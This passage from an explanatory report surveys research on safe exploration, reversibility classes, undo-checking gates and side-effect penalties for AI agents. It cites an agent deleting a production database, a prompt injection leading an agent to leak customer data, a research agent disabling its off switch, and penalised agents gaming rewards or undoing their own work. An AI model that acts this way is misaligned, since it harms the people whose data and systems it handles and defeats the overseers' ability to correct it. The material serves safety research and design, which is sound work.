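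Turchetta and colleagues also mention that roboticists had tuned a quadrotor's controller with a predecessor of the algorithm that lacked return routes. Later researchers have extended safe exploration to non-linear systems and to problems that change over time, judging by the literature that *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) cites.

Two of the assumptions are hard to meet in a computer system. The proof requires the agent to know where each action leads and to be unsure only whether the destination is safe. A rover can predict that driving north will take it further north, but the agent in the Prisma case may not have known that its command would wipe anything.

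The other assumption is that similar states are about equally safe. At PocketOS, the staging and production volumes had the same name, so an agent that judged similarity by name would have treated them as about equally safe to delete.

### Room to explore earned by good results

In conservative exploration, an agent earns the right to experiment through its results. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an organisation already has a baseline policy, such as its current way of doing the job. At every time $t$, the agent's total expected reward must be at least a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned:

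$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} E[r_i]\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} E[r_i^{\text{base}}].$$

If the baseline earns 10 a day and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the agent must average at least 9 a day. Each day on the baseline adds 1 to its margin. After nine such days it can run one experiment that might earn nothing, since 90 over ten days still meets the requirement.

At intervals, the agent works out which policy would be best if everything it is unsure of turned out well. It tries that policy next if a pessimistic estimate of its total reward from doing so still meets the requirement, and otherwise it follows the baseline. Garcelon and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as the unconstrained algorithm they built on. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, their agent first followed the baseline, then mixed in experiments, and finally behaved much like an unconstrained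 learner. It never broke the requirement, whereas the unconstrained algorithm often did in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps.

This is close to how an employer might ease someone through probation, but the guarantee doesn't cover permanent mistakes, because it assumes that every policy will eventually take the agent from any state to any other. The budget is also the wrong tool for irreversible harm, because it lets an agent build up enough margin to risk a disaster. In the example above, an agent that followed the baseline for 1,009 days, or nearly three years, would have enough margin to risk the production database on an experiment that might lose 1,000.

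*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) closes part of this gap by requiring the agent's expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode. Good performance in one episode can then no longer offset a large expected loss in another. But expected reward is still an average, so an agent can still meet the requirement while running a small enough risk of disaster.

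### Why an agent that tries everything meets disaster

Agents that explore cautiously may miss something valuable in the parts of their environment they leave unexplored. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that refuse to accept such gaps. These agents are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate, which means that their choices eventually become as good as possible from whatever situation they are in. Even an agent in Hell can meet this standard. The paper proves that, with probability 1, an asymptotically optimal agent will end up "destroyed" or "incapacitated".

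The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to secure near-maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action $n$ times and never tries it again. Another possible environment looks identical so far, but attempt $n+1$ there brings maximal reward forever. To be optimal there as well, the agent has to try again. The same is true after every further attempt, so the agent must keep repeating every course of action for as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If each attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. With a 1% risk per attempt, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

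If the agent is not destroyed, it loses the ability to bring about its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. Their theorem applies to any event, including the loss of a company's data. Either the event happens, or the agent becomes unable to cause it. An owner would welcome the second outcome, which an authority ceiling can bring about from the start.

The theorem is best read as a reason to give up on building agents that are optimal in every conceivable environment. That goal is optional, and today's coding agents aren't guaranteed to meet it. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that weighs the expected benefit of exploring against its downsides may reasonably stop exploring. One of them recalls that as a child he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it.

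Their alternative is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, a person or trusted system that can choose actions on its behalf. Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor by handing over control for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time it takes the actions that seem best under its current beliefs. Its initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn, so the probability of handing over control falls towards zero. In the long run Mentee does at least as well as its mentor.

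Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The guarantee makes only Mentee's exploration safe, and only if the mentor is safe. Mentee can still wrongly judge an action to be good, and the promise that it will match the mentor applies only from the state it has reached by then.

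### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that if a mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern, an agent must either constantly ask the mentor for help or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. This is true even if the mentor never makes a fatal mistake. The agent can become independent only if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples.

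The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues adds reward to the problem, so the agent has to do its job well and avoid catastrophe. At each step the agent sees the state and may ask the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never sees its rewards, so it learns only from those answers. Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when each works separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, even if it does as well as anyone could in Hell.

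The central assumption is that knowledge transfers between similar states. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Doing what the mentor did in a similar state is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one. If $L$ is 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, the risks differ by at most 0.002.

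The agent follows the same procedure at every step:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do.
2. It searches its stored examples for the most similar state in which the mentor took that action.
3. If even the closest example is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer as a new example.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. At random intervals it also asks the mentor in familiar states, to correct its predictions.

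A wrong prediction in a familiar state adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk, because the mentor took the same action in a state no more than $\varepsilon$ away. The total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of wrong predictions, a number that stays small because the mentor's policy is learnable. The number of questions is also limited, because a bounded space can hold only so many examples that are at least $\varepsilon$ apart. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the agent safer but means it asks more questions.

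Plaut and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ so that both costs fall as the planned number of steps $T$ grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret and the number of questions each grow no faster than

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions, or separate numbers, needed to describe a state. The exponent is always below 1, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks a shrinking share of the time. The risk it adds to the mentor's own also tends to zero in total over the whole run.

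This supports reducing friction as an agent becomes familiar with a given action in a given kind of situation, regardless of how long it has been at work. The random questions in familiar states also suggest keeping some spot checks after routine supervision ends.

### How slowly the questions fade

The bound becomes very weak as $n$ grows. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent asks a question if it asks exactly $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ questions. The table leaves out the bound's constants, so only the trend is informative.

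| Dimensions ($n$) | Share of steps with a question when $T$ is 1 million | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3% | $10^4$ |
| 2 | 10% | $10^6$ |
| 5 | 32% | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 93% | $10^{202}$ |

At about 1,000 tool calls a day, the agent in the 90-day example would need almost three years to reach a million. Even if ten numbers could describe its environment, the formula would have it ask about more than half of those million calls. The theorem shows that an agent can safely ask for less help over time, but it gives no reason to expect this within a normal probation. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of existing examples, so it does not have to cover the whole space with its own questions. A company could use records of how its staff have handled the same system.

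Kosoy avoids the problem of dimensions by assuming a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how an advisor behaves. The advisor takes only safe actions and has at least a small chance of taking the best one. The agent takes an action itself only if every hypothesis it still considers plausible implies that the advisor would sometimes take that action. Since the advisor never does anything unsafe, the action is safe as long as the agent hasn't discarded the true hypothesis. There is a small risk that it has, because it discards hypotheses that come to look very unlikely.

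Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor because it learns which of the advisor's safe actions is best. The number of decisions it hands over to the advisor grows with the fourth root of how far ahead it plans, so planning sixteen times further ahead only doubles that number. The difficulty is that the agent needs a list of every plausible account of its environment, and an owner who could write that list for a production system would already have resolved most of the uncertainty that makes a new agent dangerous.

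*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) replaces the mentor with trial runs. The agent can specify a policy and request a rollout, which shows what would happen if it followed that policy. In a large class of environments with permanent mistakes, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, while the total length of the rollouts grows only like $\log T$. For a software agent, the closest equivalent is a rehearsal on a copy of the system, which takes none of a human mentor's time. Plaut and colleagues object that regret and total rollout length can both grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case, because the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. This is a serious weakness when the agent works on a production database, where one action can be about as bad as possible.

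### What the mentor and the agent must get right

All guarantees that rely on a mentor depend on how safe the mentor is. The agent described by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues learns to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor, so if it learns from an administrator who deletes volumes without checking, it will do the same. The mentor also has to supply the right action, which is more demanding than approving or rejecting requests, as people usually do for today's agents.

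The agent must also see the whole state. At PocketOS it did not, and neither did Crane, who did not know what his token permitted. A mentor who also didn't know might have let the agent use the token.

The hardest requirement is that the agent recognise unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a sound measure of similarity has to treat them as very different. Plaut and colleagues assume the agent can measure similarity perfectly, but they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is a major open problem. Partly for this reason, they say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

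An owner can rely less on the agent's judgement by defining what counts as familiar. A rule that treats every volume with a new identifier as unfamiliar, whatever its name, would have sent the PocketOS deletion to a person. But it would also prevent an agent that creates and deletes test databases all day from ever becoming independent, because each database has a new identifier. A better rule would use facts relevant to the potential harm, such as whether the agent created the volume and whether a live application is connected to it. The hosting platform can supply those facts, so the agent does not have to guess them.

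## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Graduated friction applies mainly to irreversible actions, so an owner needs a way to recognise them before the agent acts. A command's name is rarely enough, as the difference between Railway's dashboard and its API showed. A useful label must account for what the action affects, which copies exist and who can restore them.

### Five classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five Reversibility Classes and suggests how freely an agent may act in each.

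| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
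| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An action is R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the authority condition. Railway kept separate copies of the data, but neither the agent nor Crane could restore them, so the deletion was R3 at best.

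The condition about outsiders makes any message to them R4, even if the sender can delete it afterwards. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar four-class scheme but treats a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Either label can be right, since a correction repairs a wrong meeting time but not a leaked list of patients. The stricter label is the better default for a new agent, because judging whether a correction is enough requires knowing who received the message and what they did with it.

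Zhai and colleagues also argue that how hard an action is to undo depends on the tools, not on the agent's skill. An agent that plans better still cannot unsend an email, so an owner who wants actions to be easier to undo has to change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel.

Waghmare and Sufi's software looks up each tool in a registry and then checks the details of the call. A tool's broadest effect sets its class, and a rule can lower the class only for a narrowly described use. For example, database queries that begin with SELECT normally just read data, but they can also trigger functions that change it, so beginning with SELECT is not enough to class a query as R0. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets its class. A tool missing from the registry counts as R4 unless a trusted label from its maker supports a lower class. An owner can bring some actions down to R1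 by arranging for the system to save a copy first. The software then requires confirmation of the copy before the call goes ahead, but it does not make or test the copy itself.

Sorting actions this way relies on the command the agent issued, which may not be the one that runs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell commands from real sessions. Claude Code's command-line tool altered 12.0% of those that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When it changed the backslashes, the wrong action ran with no reported error 80.7% of the time. A check is therefore more reliable the closer it is to the system that executes the command.

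### The same deletion on three tables

Suppose an agent issues the same command, to delete one table from a company's database, in three situations.

The first table is scratch work that the agent made an hour ago by copying rows from another table, which has not changed since. Nobody else has used the copy, and the agent can make it again, so deleting it is R1.

Staff use the second table to track stock. If the last backup ran at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the table at 3 p.m., thirteen hours of entries are permanently lost, so the deletion is R4 even though the table was backed up. If the agent saves a full copy just before deleting the table, but only the database administrator can restore it, the deletion is R3. If the agent can restore the copy itself, and nobody needs the table in the meantime, the deletion is R1.

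The third table holds rental prices, which outside travel sites read every minute. The agent has a complete copy and permission to restore it. Within two minutes of the deletion, though, the sites show no cars available, and some travellers book elsewhere. Restoring the table does not bring those customers back, so this deletion is R4.

A classifier that reads only the command has to give all three deletions the same class, and the only safe choice is R4. To separate them, it also needs data on who created the table, when someone last made a complete copy, who may restore it, and which programs read it. The database and the hosting platform can supply most of this. Outside programs that read the table are the hardest to find, because they may connect through an intermediate program that looks like any other internal user.

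### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools. It lists 333 of them as R0, 115 as R4 and the other 88 in between, so more than half of the tools that change anything are R4. These figures count tools regardless of how often agents use them, and irreversible calls were rare in Anthropic's sample.

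MCP also lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only, destructive or reaching outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into classes for the 481 tools they could compare with the registry, and 118 of the results differed from the registry's class. Under the makers' marks, 20 tools would run without the approval their registry class requires, including ten marked read-only that the registry rates R4. Another 41 would need approval that their registry class does not require. Some mismatch was inevitable because the translation never produces R2.

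The registry itself could be wrong. AI helped draft it, and when Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, only 75 of the ratings matched the registry. The review was also not independent, because Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches.

Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for 58 of the 68 tools that the registry put in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in the middle classes. The registry put 31 tools in R1, the class for restorable actions, which lets an agent change something without asking. Sufi left one of them in R1 and moved the other 30 to a higher class. An owner could reasonably start from the registry's R0 and R4 labels and grant R1 only after someone has tried the recovery and seen it work.

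### Restoring the old state can erase new work

In one set of trials by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a small text file and the test program then undid the edit, in some cases after another person had also changed the file. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work in all eight trials where there was a second edit. A more careful method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, and otherwise left the decision to a person. A third method, a three-way merge, compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's in all four trials where the two had changed different paragraphs, and it stopped when they had changed the same line.

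Undoing a commit, or saved version, can also fail in Git, the system most programmers use to record versions of their code. The usual method is to step back by one commit. If a colleague has committed since the agent did, this removes the colleague's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. Even when no colleague had committed, stepping back lost Git's record of a merge that had been in progress. The registry's R1 label for committing is therefore correct only under conditions the registry does not state.

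In a test with SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo its creation also deleted the colleague's row. The database matched its original state, so a check that compared only before and after would have reported success. Zhai and colleagues list creating a file as exactly reversible by deleting it, but this is true only until someone else writes in the file.

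Changes to existing rows could be undone more safely. The test program saved the old values and restored them only where the agent's values were still there. This reversed the agent's change without overwriting a colleague's later edits.

The trials were few and simple, and no two people wrote at the same moment, but they show that an action's class can change over time. An action that was R1 at noon may be R3 by one o'clock because others have built on its result. A recovery test for a shared system should check that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

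### Searching for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that searches for a specific sequence of undo steps before allowing a change. A person first records how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five types of relation. Each entry has a confidence weight $w$ between 0 and 1.

| Type | Relation | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool undoes the action exactly | $w$ |
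| T2 | The action is reversible while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool makes up for the action at a loss $\ell$, such as a fee | $w(1-\ell)$ |
| T4 | The action uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| T5 | The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Before each change, POLAR rebuilds its picture of the current state from the database and the record of earlier calls. It takes the proposed calls in reverse order, looks up an undo step for each, and joins the steps into a recovery sequence $\pi$. The weakest step sets the score of the whole sequence:

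$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u).$$

In the version Kang and colleagues tested, POLAR refuses the change if it finds no complete sequence of undo steps or if the score is below 0.80. With $w=0.9$, for example, a cancellation that loses 10% scores 0.81 and passes, and one that loses 20% scores 0.72 and fails. Because only the weakest step counts, twenty cancellations that each lose 10% also score 0.81. POLAR adds up losses only to choose between sequences that have already passed. A high score means that POLAR has found a recovery path, but it has not carried out the steps.

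Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain. Average task reward rose in eight of the eighteen combinations. The clearest gains were on the airline tasks, where the four weaker models improved by 0.11 to 0.18. The two strongest models lost reward in five of their six combinations. The score of gpt-oss-120B on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

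Many of the blocked calls at the shop were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers can legitimately request. POLAR blocked them because they have effects outside the system, and its score does not depend on whether the customer asked for them.

The airline gains may not come from the search for undo steps. In a test with one of the weaker models, Kang and colleagues removed every relation except T1. No airline tool has an exact inverse, so this version refused almost every change, yet reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blocking wrong bookings is probably enough to raise a weak agent's score. Task reward also does not measure how much harm the gate prevented.

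The losses for stronger models fit the case for easing limits as an agent proves competent, since a veto does more harm when more of the blocked actions were right. But this evidence comes from only six models, all much weaker than the agents companies now deploy. Asking the user might also have avoided many of the losses at the shop. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks, but their records were not reliable enough to report how it performed.

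### Learning from experience what can be undone

Both systems depend on people writing down what each tool does. In earlier research, agents learned this for themselves.

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together. One did the task and the other learned to return to the starting state. The agent could take action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min},$$

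where $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the value that the reset policy expects after the action. If a successful return earns 1 and a failed one 0, this value is the estimated probability of getting back. When it was too low, the reset policy took over. The permitted area grew as the reset policy improved, which makes this an early form of graduated friction.

In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets of the environment by 78% without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In a simulation where a robot arm pushed a puck, the agent eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets. But Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed rescuing.

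*There Is No Turning Back* (2021) estimates reversibility from the order of events. Its co-author Ferret explains the idea in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by comparing a dropped glass with a dropped rubber ball. The glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor. The ball bounces back, so "high" comes before "low" only about half the time. A neural network learns from shuffled pairs of moments in recorded runs to predict which came first. If it predicts the order with enough confidence, the agent treats the step between the two moments as irreversible, and is either penalized for taking it or must choose another.

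The choice between a penalty and a ban matters in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck against walls. Ferret estimates that about half the levels require at least one irreversible push, so a perfectly enforced ban would make them unsolvable. An agent that was only penalised solved nearly all of them. Irreversible pushes were hard to recognise, because they made up only about 1% of actions and some pushes that looked irreversible could be undone. In one example, the player could free a box from a wall, but only with 17 further actions.

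The order of events also depends on how the recorded agent behaves. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, point out that if an agent nearly always acts the same way, or seldom revisits a state, the network can mistake reversible steps for irreversible ones and the reverse. Their alternative counts how often the agent gets back to where it was within $K$ steps. After each attempt it updates the estimate for that action,

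$$\Phi \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\Phi+\alpha y,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the agent returned and 0 if it did not, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the estimate changes. For an action the agent has never tried, $\Phi$ is whatever number the designer entered at the start. On an agent's first day with a database, that is true of every action. The method cut falls by over 99.8% in a game about walking along a cliff, but mainly because the program could put the agent back on its previous square. An owner who could do that with a production database would have little need for an estimate.

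People can supply some of the missing experience. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes an agent that learns from human labels to recognise irreversible states, then asks for help when it seems to be in one. To reduce the labelling in a run that passes a point of no return and never recovers, the paper has a person label the middle step, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. A run of 1,000 steps then needs only about ten labels. But an agent must pass the point of no return before anyone can label it, so for a production system, staff restore logs or a trial restore on a copy are better sources.

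### Reversible steps with a permanent result

A sequence of actions can be irreversible even when each action is correctly labeled as reversible on its own. Suppose an agent has access to a table and its only copy. It can safely delete either one, because it can restore the data from the other. If it classifies both deletions before it starts, each is R1, but together they destroy the data. The remedy is to classify each action again just before it runs, based on the state that earlier actions have left. POLAR makes this possible by rebuilding the state, provided that the state includes a list of copies.

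Other sequences cause harm by moving information. In an example from *LatentRiskBench* (2026), an agent summarising customer feedback collects internal notes, extracts details that identify customers, and accepts a planted instruction to share the summary outside the company. Reading the notes changes nothing, and sending a summary looks ordinary. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* that checks confined to the next step will miss such cases, and that no method can predict every sequence an agent might go on to produce. A practical check can at least cover the actions the agent has already taken.

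Waghmare and Sufi's software does this with a rule they call a session guard. Once an agent has read data, any action that could send data out becomes R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to records of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two benchmarks, one of which includes prompt injections. In 29 runs, the attacker succeeded and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible. The guard would have stopped that action in all 29, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have stopped it in 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 only because it treats a request for a web page as a possible leak, since the address can carry data out.

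The extra protection would have added only nine approval requests across 1,209 runs without an attack, with 1,904 from the guard and 1,895 from the simple rule. But either total is about 22% of all the calls in those runs, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request. Many of the tasks were customer service, where changing a booking is part of the job, so an agent that mainly reads files would trigger fewer requests. The replay also cannot show which requests people would have approved. Still, an owner who required approval for everything from R2 upwards would soon have a strong incentive to relax the rule for routine actions.

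### Why reversibility is not severity

Emailing a customer an invoice with a misspelt name is R4 because nobody can recall the email, but it does almost no harm. Cancelling a \$30,000 order that the supplier will reinstate for a 10% fee is R2, but undoing it costs \$3,000. A system that set friction by class alone would hold up the email and might let the cancellation through on a pre-approved budget.

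Some rating scales combine severity with reversibility. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reserves its top rating for irreversible damage, system compromise and data loss, and rates concerning but reversible actions as medium. By contrast, Eysenbach and colleagues' agent treated every manual reset as equally bad. They note that a broken wine glass should count for more than a block pushed out of reach.

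In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) separate reversibility from five other factors that affect risk: how harmful the action's direct output is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on the affected part, and whether anyone can intervene before the action takes effect. They varied these one at a time in recorded agent tasks and tested 20 models. When they removed the chance to intervene, models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases the models had previously handled safely. An owner who lifts an approval requirement therefore cannot assume that the agent will compensate by being more careful.

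For deciding on friction, reversibility matters through the loss $L$ in the review threshold. That loss has three parts:

$$L=D+R+(1-q)P.$$

$D$ is the harm that restoring will not undo, $R$ is the cost of restoring, $q$ is the chance that restoring works, and $P$ is the further loss if it fails. The table applies this to the three deletions. As in the earlier example, a review costs \$20 and catches 90% of mistakes. For the stock and price tables, restoring costs \$50, works 99% of the time, and adds a \$20,000 loss if it fails. The scratch table costs \$5 to rebuild. These figures are all invented.

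| Deleted table | Harm that restoring will not undo ($D$) | Total expected loss ($L$) | Review pays above an error rate of |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scratch table | \$0 | \$5 | never |
| Stock table, fresh copy | \$300 | \$550 | 4.0% |
| Stock table, nightly backup only | \$5,300 | \$5,550 | 0.40% |
| Price table, fresh copy | \$15,000 | \$15,250 | 0.15% |

The learning agent in the 90-day example would need approval to delete the stock table until about day 23 if only the nightly backup existed. With a fresh copy, it would never need approval, because its error rate was never above 2%. For the price table, it would need approval until about day 38 even with a perfect copy, because most of the loss comes from travellers who have already booked elsewhere. Waghmare and Sufi's suggested rule for R4 would always require approval for that table, whatever the agent's record.

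## Charging agents for effects they cannot undo

So far the loss $L$ has been part of the owner's calculation. A designer can also put a price on permanent changes into the agent's own objective, so that the agent weighs them against the task each time it chooses an action. The usual form is the reward minus a coefficient times a measure of side effects, meaning changes to the environment that the task did not require. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of

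$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is a state to compare it with, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

As in Sokoban, a penalty can allow some irreversible actions that a ban would forbid. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty stops an agent from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but not from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

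### Counting lost options

Relative reachability measures how much an action has put out of reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi E\big[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r\le 1$ discounts slow routes. If $\gamma_r=1$, $R$ is the best possible chance of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

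$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

Suppose an empty room is four squares by four, and the squares along the top wall are numbered 1 to 4, with a box on 2 and an agent on 3. The agent can push but not pull, so it can slide a box along a wall but not move it away from the wall, and it can never move a box out of a corner. The agent earns 1 for clearing square 2 and loses 0.02 for each action. It can push the box into the corner in one action and earn 0.98, or walk around the box and push it to square 3, which takes five actions and earns 0.90.

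The agent can always walk round the box, so only the box's position matters here. Before the push, the box can reach 4 of the 16 squares. In the corner it can reach only one, so with $\gamma_r=1$ the penalty $d_{RR}$ is 3/16, or about 0.19. Pushing the box to square 3 incurs no penalty, because the box can still reach all four squares from there. The agent therefore takes the longer route once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.43.

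A simpler measure gives a penalty of 1 whenever the agent cannot restore the earlier state. It would give the right answer in this room, but it does not distinguish large losses from small ones. Pushing a box from the middle of the room against a wall puts 12 squares out of reach, four times as many as pushing it from square 2 into the corner, but the measure would give both pushes a penalty of 1. In Krakovna and colleagues' own grid, no push could be exactly undone, so this measure penalized every push equally, and agents using it pushed the box into the corner.

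Attainable utility preservation (AUP) counts goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect after taking action $a$. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$. In the later version by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward is

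$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Breaking a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve. An agent that keeps arbitrary goals attainable will therefore often keep the right one attainable too, even if nobody has told it which goal that is.

The agent in the room has three auxiliary goals: the box in the near corner, the box on square 3, and the agent itself in the opposite corner. Each goal is worth 1, multiplied by 0.996 for every step needed to reach it. Pushing the box into the corner makes the second goal impossible, which changes that goal's value by 0.98. It barely affects the other two, so the average change across the three goals is 0.33. Taking the longer route loses the agent about 0.02 in total.

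With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, walking alone changes how attainable each goal is, and the penalty is 0.37 for the longer route and 0.25 for pushing the box into the corner. The agent would then never take the longer route, whatever the value of $\lambda$. It would push the box into the corner or, if $\lambda$ were above about 3.9, do nothing. Turner and colleagues also found in their experiments that heavy discounting penalised movement, and that a discount factor of 0.996 worked best in the grid with a box.

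Unlike relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, AUP also penalizes gains, because an agent about to be switched off would gain a lot by disabling the switch. When Turner and colleagues penalized only losses, their agent disabled the switch. But AUP can also discourage useful improvements.

### Three points of comparison

The simplest way to measure an agent's effects is to compare the current state with the starting state, but this also charges the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grids, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with either penalty took it off the belt before the customer could eat it. They scored 0, where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. On a live database, the same objective would give an agent a reason to block customers' orders, because nobody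 can undo an order once it has shipped.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes that incentive, but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work after being rewarded for it. In a second grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the penalty counts the intact vase as a side effect at every later step. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An agent working on a database might repair a failing backup job, collect the reward and then disable the job again.

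Stepwise inaction compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for each change, when it also earns the reward, so it has no reason to undo its own work. This method passed both tests but can miss delayed harm. A vase put on the belt doesn't break until it falls, and by then the outcome of doing nothing also includes the broken vase. To catch this, the agent has to simulate what would follow from acting and from doing nothing if it then stayed idle.

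Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where an idle driver would crash and spill the coffee anyway, so spilling it while driving carries no penalty. An agent halfway through moving a database could be in the same position. If stopping would lose the data anyway, the agent gets no penalty for losing it.

### Results in grids and SafeLife

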